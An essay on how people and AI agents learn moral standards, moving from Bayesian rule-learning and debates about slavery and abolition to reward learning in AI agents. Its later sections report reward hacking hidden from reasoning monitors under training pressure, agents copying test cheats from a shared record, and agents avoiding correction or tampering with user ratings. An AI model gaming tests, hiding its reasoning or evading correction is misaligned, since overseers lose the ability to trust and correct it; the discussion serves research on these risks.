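Even in monkeys, knowing what benefits someone and choosing to do it can be separate. Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps (2020), in *Anterior cingulate cortex*, discuss an experiment in which researchers removed this region from monkeys' brains. The monkeys could no longer learn which new acts would benefit another monkey, but they kept performing the helpful acts they had already learned.

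*Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict* (Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2023) studied choices that earned the participant money but gave someone else electric shocks. The best-fitting model predicted the money and the shocks separately, and combined the two predictions only when the participant chose. Participants differed in how much weight they gave to each, so two people could expect a choice to cause the same number of shocks and still choose differently.

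### From examples to rules

People also have to learn how far a rule extends. Most people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, yet few parents explain the difference. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), proposed that children could learn the distinction from examples using the *size principle*. If several rules fit the examples, a learner should favor the one that forbids the fewest things, because a broader rule would probably have produced more varied examples.

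Suppose a new nurse hears colleagues criticise three things that staff said to patients, and all three were false statements. She considers two rules:

- Do not tell patients falsehoods.
- Do not leave patients with false beliefs, whether by lying to them or by failing to correct them.

Suppose the first rule forbids 10 kinds of conduct and the second forbids 40, including those 10. If the examples are random violations of the true rule, the probability of the three she heard about is (1/10)³ on the first rule and (1/40)³ on the second. The first is 64 times as large. If she started out thinking the rules equally likely, she should now believe in the narrower one with probability

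64 / (64 + 1) ≈ 0.98

People often need even less evidence. Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants in the earlier work inferred from a single violation that a rule covered only intentional acts. They suggest that people expect this because most rules they learned before were of that kind. In the nurse's case, one example multiplies the odds of the narrow rule over the broad one by 4. If she already thought the narrow rule 9 times as likely as the broad one, it is now 36 times as likely, a probability of about 0.97.

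This is a sensible way to find out which rule her colleagues follow. Its weak point is that it assumes the examples are random. Colleagues notice lies more easily than silences, so she may hear only about lies even if the staff think both are wrong. Even if she identifies their rule correctly, she still has to ask whether it is a good one.

### Railton's case for trusting what people learn

Railton's earlier moral realism linked a person's good to what a fully informed version of that person would want. More recently, he has argued that moral learning can be rational. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he argues that the brain systems behind moral intuitions are flexible and learn from wide experience, much as a chess player's sense of a good move does, so these intuitions are not crude reflexes.

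"Learning" implies success, so Railton needs a standard for judging whether a learner has succeeded. He uses features that most moral theories share, so that he doesn't have to choose one theory. In *Moral Learning*, he looks for attitudes that are impartial, general and consistent, that do not rest on anyone's special authority, that guide thought and action, and that respond to the harm or benefit to everyone affected.

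Railton thinks ordinary learning tends to produce such attitudes. To predict what other people will do, a child has to represent how things seem to them as well as to herself, just as an animal finds its way better with a mental map than with a memory of what it saw on its left. Most people also find it unpleasant to imagine another person's pain, so the child's predictions affect what she wants. Railton suggests that psychopathy may partly be a failure of this kind of learning.

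Some evidence does not fit the idea that children simply absorb what the adults around them reward. By the age of three or four, children treat hurting someone as more serious than breaking a social rule, and they resist hurting someone even if an adult in authority makes a rule allowing it. From about the age of six, a few children in meat-eating families become vegetarians and give animal suffering as their reason.

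Railton also informally polled students in his ethics classes, in groups of roughly 30 to 50. In one recent class, 59 percent said they should not push the man off the footbridge. Nearly as many, 58 percent, refused to beckon a man onto the track, which involves no violence, and 70 percent would push a man onto a suicide bomber to save the passengers on a bus. A stored aversion to shoving people explains this pattern poorly. Although 41 percent had said pushing the man off the footbridge was the right choice, when Railton asked how it would affect their trust in a friend who had done so, 78 percent said they would trust the friend less and nobody said more.

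Railton suggests that the students correctly sensed something about the character of people who could bring themselves to push. Several studies link willingness to push with lower empathy or higher scores on tests of psychopathy. If he is right, the unease is partly a prediction about people, and a fairly good one. But it doesn't establish whether pushing is wrong, because a callous person can do the right thing. Railton accepts this. By the end of one term 56 percent of the students favored pushing, and he says this doesn't show that they were right.

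### A child in a slaveholding society

Feedback may also just teach people what their community rewards. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) replies to Railton that good intuitions require representative experience and feedback that matches the values we really hold. For example, a rat whose favorite food contains a slow, tasteless poison will learn to like the food more and more. Greene thinks our intuitions work reasonably well for everyday dealings within a group, but the feedback people get within their group often reinforces hostility between groups.

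A society that approves of slavery is a hard test for any theory that people learn morality from feedback. Suppose two brothers grow up on a plantation, and each sometimes hits an enslaved boy. Their father's approval is worth 4 to each of them. The boy's crying is worth −3 to the older brother and −6 to the younger, who is more sensitive. After enough repetitions, the value each brother has stored for hitting the boy will settle at 4 − 3 = 1 for the older and 4 − 6 = −2 for the younger, so the older will keep hitting him and the younger will stop. Both have learned accurately from their feedback, and neither will ever get a prediction error showing that he gives the crying too little or too much weight.

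The size principle makes the problem worse. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir study norms that apply to some groups and not to others. Suppose half the people the brothers know are enslaved, and that on five occasions an adult scolds someone for beating a free person. If the rule forbade beating anyone, the chance that all five victims would be free is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. The brothers can reasonably conclude that the rule protects only free people, which is a correct description of the rule their community enforces.

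Railton recognises that people learn badly from a skewed sample of experience. He notes that children seem to learn bias gradually, with implicit bias not fully established until about age six, and that members of a despised group often absorb the same low opinion of it. He infers that people can unlearn prejudice if their experience changes. His best example is the rapid change in attitudes toward gay people. As more gay people came out, others discovered that they had already been living and working alongside them, and prejudice fell, most of all among the young. Greene adds that this case may be unusually favorable, because gay children are born into every kind of family, including hostile ones, whereas racist white parents will not unexpectedly have a black child.

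Slaveholders, however, had plenty of contact with enslaved people. Railton can reply that contact alone is not enough, and that research supports shared work toward common goals in which people take one another's perspective. That is a good reply, but slavery prevented this kind of work, so the people with the most power to change the arrangement were the least likely to be corrected by experience.

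They were also at least partly aware of the suffering. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the historian Christopher Brown, the interviewer notes that antislavery feeling was widespread by the 1780s and perhaps earlier. Brown replies that nearly every moral tradition had described slavery as in some way against nature, but that people found ways to justify it, for instance by explaining why particular groups should be enslaved. People thus explained away the signal Railton relies on. They may also lose that signal by watching others. *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that people's empathy for someone in pain can rise or fall after they watch how empathically others respond, so the younger brother may come to mind the crying less just by watching his father.

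But many of the justifications were factual claims, such as that enslaved people could not look after themselves. A learner who tests predictions could discover that these claims were false, which would leave anyone who already thought slavery needed a justification without those ones. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* similarly argues that even if sophisticated learning produced our intuitions, philosophers need some reason to trust them before using them in an argument.

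### Emancipation as an experiment

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks societies can correct moral biases that individuals cannot. Anderson (2015) argues that traditional moral arguments, such as appeals to the Golden Rule, did little to shift proslavery opinion in the United States, because power and racism had biased the people who needed persuading. She recommends methods closer to those of science, including techniques for removing bias and what she calls *experiments in living*. This extends John Dewey's idea that we test value judgments by living in accordance with them.

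Anderson treats emancipation as an experiment of this kind, and the British colonies in the Caribbean are the clearest case. Parliament ended slavery there from 1834, although most freed people had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Planters predicted that freed people would take revenge and refuse to work without the whip. Many abolitionists predicted that free workers would produce more than enslaved ones because they would be working for themselves.

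The planters were wrong about revenge, since there was no general massacre of former owners. They were also wrong that freed people would be idle. In Jamaica, many left the plantations and worked hard farming their own plots. Sugar output there roughly halved, contrary to the abolitionists' predictions. In Barbados there was little spare land, so most freed people stayed on the estates, and sugar production held up.

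Whether the experiment succeeded depends on the measure used. Jamaica's exports suggested failure, and slaveholders in the United States cited it as a warning. But it succeeded in letting people choose their work, keep their families together and avoid the whip, though this success was limited because many of them remained poor. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, emphasises that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of their work, and so helped shape what others understood freedom to mean. She argues that bias is more likely to be corrected when everyone affected by an experiment helps design and interpret it.

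There was a purely factual reason to include freed people, who knew more than anyone else about what slavery had done to them. A study that ignored them would have thrown away its best evidence. But a planter could have accepted all this evidence and still cared only about sugar. Counting Jamaica as a success requires two assumptions that the experiment did not test: that freed people's lives matter in their own right, and that a Jamaican's decision to grow her own food is not a harm just because it leaves her former owner short of workers.

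It is also unclear how much the results changed anyone's mind. The fall in sugar exports disappointed many people in Britain, but hardly any of them proposed restoring slavery. If they had opposed slavery because they expected it to be less productive than free labour, they should have reconsidered. Most of them evidently had another reason, and lower sugar exports could not be evidence against it.

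### Kitcher on moral problems

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the British philosopher Philip Kitcher describes ethics as a technology that people developed because their concern for one another was too limited for them to live together easily. He calls the underlying problem *altruism failure*, one person's failure to respond to another's needs or wishes. He argues that moral progress consists of solving problems like this, as progress in medicine consists largely of curing diseases, and that it doesn't require a picture of the perfect society.

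One difficulty is deciding what counts as a solution. If the problem is conflict, slaveholders partly solved it with patrols, passes and whips, while emancipation in the United States came through a civil war and led to years of racist violence. A prediction that abolition would quickly bring peace would have been badly wrong. Kitcher can answer that patrols only suppressed the symptoms of the problem, which was that slaveholders did not respond to the needs of the people they enslaved. On this view, the problem remained even when a plantation was quiet.

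In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher adds a way to identify and solve such problems. Everyone affected should discuss the matter using the best available information, each trying to find an arrangement the others can live with. His account implies that slaveholders and enslaved people who discussed slavery on these terms would not have kept it. Nobody ever observed such a discussion, because slavery depended on preventing it.

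The closest thing to a test I can find is one of Kitcher's own examples, the American Quaker John Woolman. From the 1740s Woolman visited Quaker slaveholders and talked to them about slavery. In 1776 the Quakers' Philadelphia meeting forbade its members to own slaves. This fits Kitcher's account fairly well, even though enslaved people had no place in the meeting. But Quakers already believed that there was something of God in every person, so Woolman could appeal to a conviction his listeners shared. Most slaveholders outside the Society of Friends kept their slaves.

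Kitcher's conditions also include the most important moral assumption, that people should look for an arrangement everyone affected can live with. A slaveholder who looks for an arrangement the people he enslaves can live with has already stopped treating them as property. If he only wants the best terms for himself, he may learn exactly what they want and use it to bargain. Kitcher could reply that any discussion needs some rules, and that these are fairer than the alternatives. I agree, but "fairer" is a moral judgment, and an agent that accepts only what it can check would need some other reason to accept it.

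### Knowledge, forecasts and attitudes

In the experiments on individuals, people mostly got better at forecasting or changed their attitudes. Maier's participants learned which kind of choice would lead to outcomes they liked. Lockwood's participants learned which symbols earned money for a stranger, and the new nurse learned which rule her colleagues enforced.

Abolition involved both kinds of change and probably something more. People's forecasts improved when they learned that freed slaves did not slaughter their former owners, and many people came to care about those they had ignored. Whether they also gained moral knowledge depends partly on what experience can contribute to it. *Moral Experience* describes two views. Rationalists hold that experience matters only because it informs us about non-moral facts. Empiricists hold that experience of particular situations can reveal moral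 truths that we could not have reached by reasoning alone. On the rationalist view, emancipation gave people new facts, to which they applied a moral principle they already had grounds to accept. An empiricist can say that someone who listened to Frederick Douglass describe his childhood in slavery came to see directly that slavery was wrong. But the empiricist then has to explain why slaveholders, who witnessed similar suffering every week, did not see this.

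I think people did gain moral knowledge, provided they were already entitled to believe that anyone's suffering counts against what causes it. The evidence from the Caribbean then supported strong conclusions about slavery and undermined nearly every excuse for it. Without that belief, people could have learned from the same evidence only about sugar, wages and how angry people were likely to behave. The enslaved knew without the experiment that slavery was bad for them. Their owners needed to learn that this mattered, and a planter could have predicted the sugar harvest correctly every year without learning it.

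## AI agents that learn values from experience, 2016 to December 2026

### An agent that asks what is ethical

Most people start life with some dislike of other people's pain, so experience can teach them morality by building on it. The designers of an artificial agent have to decide what it will start with. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) proposes an agent that starts out uncertain about which acts are ethical and treats the answer as a hidden fact about the world, which it can investigate like any other.

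They illustrated this with a deliberately absurd problem from an earlier forum post, *Cake, or death!* An agent thinks that either baking people cakes or killing people is ethical, and that the two are equally likely. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. Asking earns 0, as does choosing the unethical option.

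| Plan | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what the companion calls ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent designed by Abel and colleagues does best by asking. An earlier agent, designed by Stuart Armstrong, might avoid asking. It maximised a weighted average of the possible ethical standards, and the weights changed as it learned, so an answer could change its aims and lead it to do worse by its present ones. If it foresaw that a nurse would call lying wrong, it might also lie before she could say so. In Abel and colleagues' design, the ethical standard stays fixed while the agent's beliefs about it change. The agent therefore can't make its task easier by staying ignorant, and if it expects to hear that lying is wrong, it must already think that lying is probably wrong.

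A checking agent needs observations that bear directly on moral claims, and the companion's answer is one only because the model assumes that the companion is always right and that the agent knows this. Suppose the companion is right with probability r. After hearing that baking is ethical, the agent expects a utility of r from baking and 3(1 − r) from killing, so it still kills three people if r is below 0.75. The agent also cannot measure r, because the problem ends as soon as it bakes or kills, and it never observes whether it did the right thing.

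The result also depends on the rewards of 1 and 3. The model has no penalty for killing people if killing is wrong. If that mistake carried a penalty of 3, killing at once would be worth 0 on average, and even an agent with nobody to ask would bake. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* explains that an agent can weight each moral theory's rewards by its confidence in the theory and add them up, provided the theories share a scale. It is often unclear how to construct such a scale. In Cake or Death, the designers set it when they chose the rewards.

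In a second problem, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether she cares more about the object or about the robot. It can take a short route through the fire, take a longer and safer route, or ask her first, which lowers its reward by 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask. By their figures, though, the long route is worth 5.7, while asking first is worth at most 5.2 if she prefers the robot and 6 if she prefers the object. A robot that thinks these equally likely expects at most 5.6 from asking, so it does slightly better by taking the long route. Asking is better only if the robot is more than 62.5 percent sure that she prefers the object. So whether it is worth asking about someone's values depends on what the agent already believes about them.

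Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that Cake or Death makes killing three people the morally best act in one of its possible situations. A person whose companion said that killing was ethical would conclude that something was wrong with the companion. This agent has no moral belief secure enough to support that conclusion, so it isn't enough to reply that the example is partly a joke and that the agent is just ignorant at the start. Its designers could make it almost certain from the start that killing is wrong, but then it would not have learned this from experience.

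### Rewards that come from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Richard Sutton and David Silver, the researcher behind the Go program AlphaGo, propose that agents learn mainly from *grounded rewards*, which come from measured consequences. They think that agents trained on judgments people make before seeing an act's consequences can't get much better than those people. If an expert underrates a good strategy, the agent will never learn to use it. Someone who tells an agent which act is ethical makes this kind of judgment.

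A grounded reward can still come from a person, if the person reports a consequence rather than judging in advance. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence, while an expert who reads the recipe and calls it good is judging in advance. Similarly, a nurse's approval of what the assistant plans to tell a patient is a judgment in advance, and the consequence is reported when the patient says a month later that she is glad to have heard it.

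The world contains far more signals than any agent should maximise, including profit, exam results, hunger, energy use and likes. Silver and Sutton suggest choosing among them with a reward function that can itself learn. In one version, a neural network converts the agent's interactions with the user and the environment into a single number. The agent tries to maximise that number, while the user's feedback adjusts how the network calculates it.

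One of their examples is a user who asks an assistant to improve her fitness. The network might combine her heart rate, sleep and steps. With invented numbers, the lower level could work like this:

reward = a × (fall in resting heart rate) + b × (hours of sleep) + c × (thousands of steps)

The weights a, b and c all start at 1. The assistant tries a hard training plan for one month and a gentle one for another, and measures the results.

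| Plan | Fall in heart rate | Hours of sleep | Thousands of steps | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 6 | 6 | 14 | 26 | 31 |
| Gentle | 4 | 8 | 9 | 21 | 32.5 |

The hard plan scores higher on the first reward, so the assistant recommends it. But the user was exhausted during the hard month and rated it 3 out of 10, while she rated the gentle month 8. The upper level then searches for weights that rank the months as she did. Weights of 1, 3 and 0.5 produce that ranking, and the assistant recommends the gentle plan when it uses them.

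Unlike a plain reward learner, this agent can discover that it was pursuing the wrong mixture of things. It resembles Dewey's walker, who gave up her trip to the lake when she learned what it involved. The assistant can also check its predictions at both levels, about the user's heart rate at the lower level and the user's satisfaction at the upper one. However, nothing checks whether the user's satisfaction is the right guide. Silver and Sutton themselves note that the user's feedback can be seen as the agent's single overall objective, with everything else serving it.

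The user's answer can depend on when the assistant asks. At the end of the month she may prefer the gentle plan, but at seventy she may wish she had trained harder. Both answers would be grounded in consequences, so the assistant would need another way to decide which should set the weights. On the ward, a patient who has slept well after a false report may rate her stay 9. Her rating measures how the stay felt to her, and she doesn't know about the lie, so the upper level would raise the weight of whatever signals the lie improved.

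### Whether feedback can correct the reward

Critics have objected that a capable agent could score highly on any such mixture of signals while doing things the user would hate. The fitness assistant could raise her step count by disabling her car or persuading an athletic neighbour to wear her tracker, or improve her sleep figures with a sedative. Present assistants mostly suggest a walk, but a more capable agent would have more ways to raise these figures. Adjusting the weights only selects a different mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps, which doesn't help if a capable agent could maximise every available mixture in a harmful way.

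Another objection is that the agent may try to avoid correction. Designers already fix faulty rewards by watching what an agent does and changing the reward or the training when they dislike it, which works as long as the agent doesn't plan around it. An agent that can predict the user's complaint can also predict that the complaint will change its reward, and that it will then stop doing what currently earns the most, so it has a reason to keep her from noticing what it does. If its real objective is her rating, it has a reason to tamper with the rating instead, like the assistant that entered tens on the bedside tablet.

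The objection most relevant to moral belief is that such an agent might understand people very well without caring what happens to them. Suppose it sees a nurse sit for an hour with a frightened patient. It learns that company calms frightened patients and that this nurse is willing to provide it. Neither fact makes it want to calm anyone, unless calm patients already bring it reward. Most people pick up such desires from those they admire, but critics attribute this to innate social drives. Language models acquire humane habits differently, because their first stage of training teaches them directly to produce text like the text they observe. An agent that learned almost entirely from its own rewards would have neither these drives nor this training.

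Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to step in, and may be harder to interpret. Their main answer is that people can correct a bad reward gradually. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. They add that an agent could notice when it was causing distress and change its behavior. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which they say may slow any runaway improvement. They don't claim that this guarantees good results.

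A defender can add that the critics' argument is most convincing if the reward can depend only on a short list of measurements, whereas Silver and Sutton's network receives everything that passes between the agent and the user. The network could in principle learn to give a low reward whenever the user hasn't agreed to something, even if her heart rate improves. An agent may also never come to want to tamper with its reward, because it chooses plans by the rewards it has learned to expect. Similarly, someone who has never taken heroin may have no wish to try it, even though it would feel very good. Critics reply that this gap between what an agent wants and what its reward measures is also a problem because it makes the agent's aims hard to foresee.

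The defence works well for mistakes that the user can notice and the agent has no reason to hide, such as an exhausting training plan. It is much weaker when the agent benefits from her ignorance, because the network can learn only from her feedback, and she can't complain about a sedative she hasn't discovered. Some of the critics think a good solution probably exists, perhaps a reward that makes other people's welfare matter to the agent for its own sake. But designers would build that reward because they already believed that other people's welfare matters, so the agent's concern would come from them.

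Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which has reportedly raised around a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). The article presents the proposal for learning from experience as the idea behind the company.

### Where right and wrong fit in a reward learner

Even if people could keep the reward accurate, it is not obvious which part of a reward learner would correspond to a judgment that something is wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik address this question using metanormative theory, the study of what moral, prudential and other norms have in common. They distinguish four main families of normative terms and look for something in the agent that each family could describe.

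| Family | Examples | What it could describe in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | good, bad, better | The reward for an act, or the act's place in a longer plan |
| Deontic | right, wrong, required | An act or a policy, judged by whether it maximises total reward |
| Fittingness | appropriate, justified | The choice of an act or a policy, judged in the same way |
| Reasons | a reason for, a reason against | The reward for an act, but with difficulty |

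Good matches well with reward because both come in degrees. An act can be bad on its own and still be good as part of a plan. For instance, telling a patient the truth may earn a negative reward today but belong to the policy with the highest total reward. Right doesn't come in degrees, so Knoks and Slavkovik match it with belonging to the best policy.

They begin with self-interest, because textbooks usually treat the reward as the agent's own. Sutton's remark that the right thing to do is whatever gets the reward then describes what is right for the agent, just as saving money is right for someone who wants to retire early. Morality is a separate standard, and an act that serves the agent's interests can be morally wrong. To act morally, the agent therefore needs a second reward function that represents this standard. The terms in the table apply to the second function as before, but the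 agent can't use it to find out whether the designers wrote the correct one.

The match with fittingness seems to leave out the agent's reason for acting. Knoks and Slavkovik explain fittingness with two people who give money to a medical charity, one because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes. Only the first has responded fittingly. Similarly, one assistant on the ward may tell a patient the truth because she asked for it, and another because an auditor is listening. Both perform the same act in the same situation and get the same reward, so a record of situations, acts and rewards would be the same for both unless it also included how each assistant reached its decision.

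### Why one number is a poor record of reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik are least satisfied with the match between rewards and reasons. An act usually has several reasons for and against it, of different kinds, but an ordinary reward is a single number.

Suppose the patient's request for the truth counts 6 in favor of telling her and her likely distress counts 4 against, so telling her earns a reward of 2. Another patient hasn't asked and won't be upset, but would find the information slightly useful, and telling her also earns 2. An agent that receives only the reward would treat the two cases alike. A considerate nurse would treat them differently, perhaps by staying longer with the first patient or coming back in the evening, because that patient's distress still matters after the nurse has rightly decided to tell her.

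Knoks and Slavkovik make the same point with a standard example from philosophy. Someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child was clearly right, but the promise still explains why the person should apologize to the friend. If saving the child adds 1,000 and breaking the promise subtracts 1, the total of 999 doesn't show that there was a promise.

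The loss also limits how the agent can explain its actions. If asked why it told the patient the truth, an agent with one reward can answer only that doing so maximized the reward. Knoks and Slavkovik favor designs that can explain an overall verdict by the considerations that contributed to it. Such an explanation still leaves open why those considerations matter. Two people can agree that the patient's request was the reason to tell her, but one may think requests matter because ignoring them usually has bad results, and the other because ignoring them fails to respect the person who made them.

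The formula for the reward often contains all the separate considerations, even if the agent receives only the total. A designer could instead give the agent each consideration separately. Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, whose work Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, give an agent several reward functions, one for each value, and rank them. The agent first does as well as it can on the highest-ranked value, then chooses among the equally good policies by the next value, and so on. If honesty ranks above comfort, no amount of comfort can outweigh a lie, which a single reward can't guarantee.

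However, the ranking stays the same in every situation. A child's life matters more than a promise to meet for dinner, but a promise can matter more than a child's wish for a second ice cream. An assistant that always put honesty first would correct a confused, dying patient who believed her husband was in the next room. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that one of the values is the agent's own goal, which they would count as self-interest. If that goal ranks above another value, the agent will sometimes sacrifice the other value to it.

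### Training on moral rewards

Agents can learn to act on a moral standard that someone has written down or demonstrated. In 2019, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pac-Man, in which a player collects dots and can earn 200 extra points by eating a frightened ghost. They wanted the agent to leave the ghosts alone. The agent used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from demonstrations of this behavior. It learned one policy from that reward and another from the ordinary score, and a third component chose between the two at each moment. Depending on a setting, the agent either scored more points or stopped eating ghosts, and it could still play well without eating them.

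Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that the agent acts morally in any clear sense, because the inferred reward mixes the restriction on eating ghosts with the ordinary aims of the game. Their objection may be a little strict, since people who demonstrate decent behavior also have ordinary aims. But the agent could not tell which part of the reward was supposed to be moral, and it would have learned a restriction on eating cherries just as readily.

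In 2024, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi used explicit moral rewards to train a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. One reward penalised the model for betraying a player who had just cooperated, and another was the sum of both players' payoffs. The training could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

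That transfer is encouraging, because an agent that had only memorised moves in one game would not be much use in another. Similarly, we would hope that a hospital assistant trained not to lie about scans would not lie about medicines. Still, the two rewards express different moral theories, and the same kind of training works with either. If agents trained on different rewards disagreed about a case, neither could use its success in training as evidence that the other was mistaken.

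### Training that acts on a model's reasoning

An agent may also learn something different from what its trainers meant to teach. An agent engages in *reward hacking* when it earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Training that discourages signs of reward hacking may reduce the signs without reducing the hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which this seems to have happened. The training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.

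According to the main figures quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the course of training, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80. Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, and the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout that run. This supports the view that the pressure on the model's reasoning caused the decline, although one small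 run is limited evidence.

A hospital could get a similar result by penalising its assistant whenever the assistant's notes contain the word "deceive". The assistant would get accurate feedback about the notes, but might learn to write that it had "reassured" the patient instead.

### Cheating that a record marks as accepted

Agents can also pick up a standard from one another's results, without training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test. Across 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid varied what each agent could see of its teammates' work.

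Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time in the first experiment. In teams, agents could open a shared record that listed their teammates' code and labelled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents with an empty record received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it.

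The label affected copying even when the code was identical. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning as grounds for copying, though such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behavior. Vaid favors the explanation that the agents took acceptance as permission. People similarly break a rule more readily after seeing others break it with approval.

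Permission can't fully explain the copying, because most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats still cheated. A teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that correct code can't pass. Under the checking rule, the record gave the agents good support for predicting that the cheat would pass and correct code would fail. That prediction was true, but it was no evidence about whether they should submit the cheat.

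The effect carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on the new problem, even though its record was empty, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the figure was 39 percent, so most of the difference disappeared. This is expected, because the models' weights never changed and whatever the agents had picked up was in the text in front of them. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

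Honest agents could reduce the cheating by posting a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. After one warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the recorded cheat had no label, but 82 percent still cheated if it was labeled "accepted". Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so it is uncertain how often such cheating would happen in ordinary work. But a hospital could easily create a similar situation. The assistant on the night shift might read in the handover notes that a colleague falsely told a patient her scan was clear, and that the patient slept well and rated her care 9 out of 10. The assistant would then have seen both a lie and a measure by which it succeeded.

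Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic makes, behaved quite differently from the other models. It followed the rule in every case and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same evidence as the others that cheating passed and honesty failed. An agent that chose its standards by what worked in the record would have had reason to cheat, so Claude Opus 5.5 could not have learned from the record to prefer honesty.
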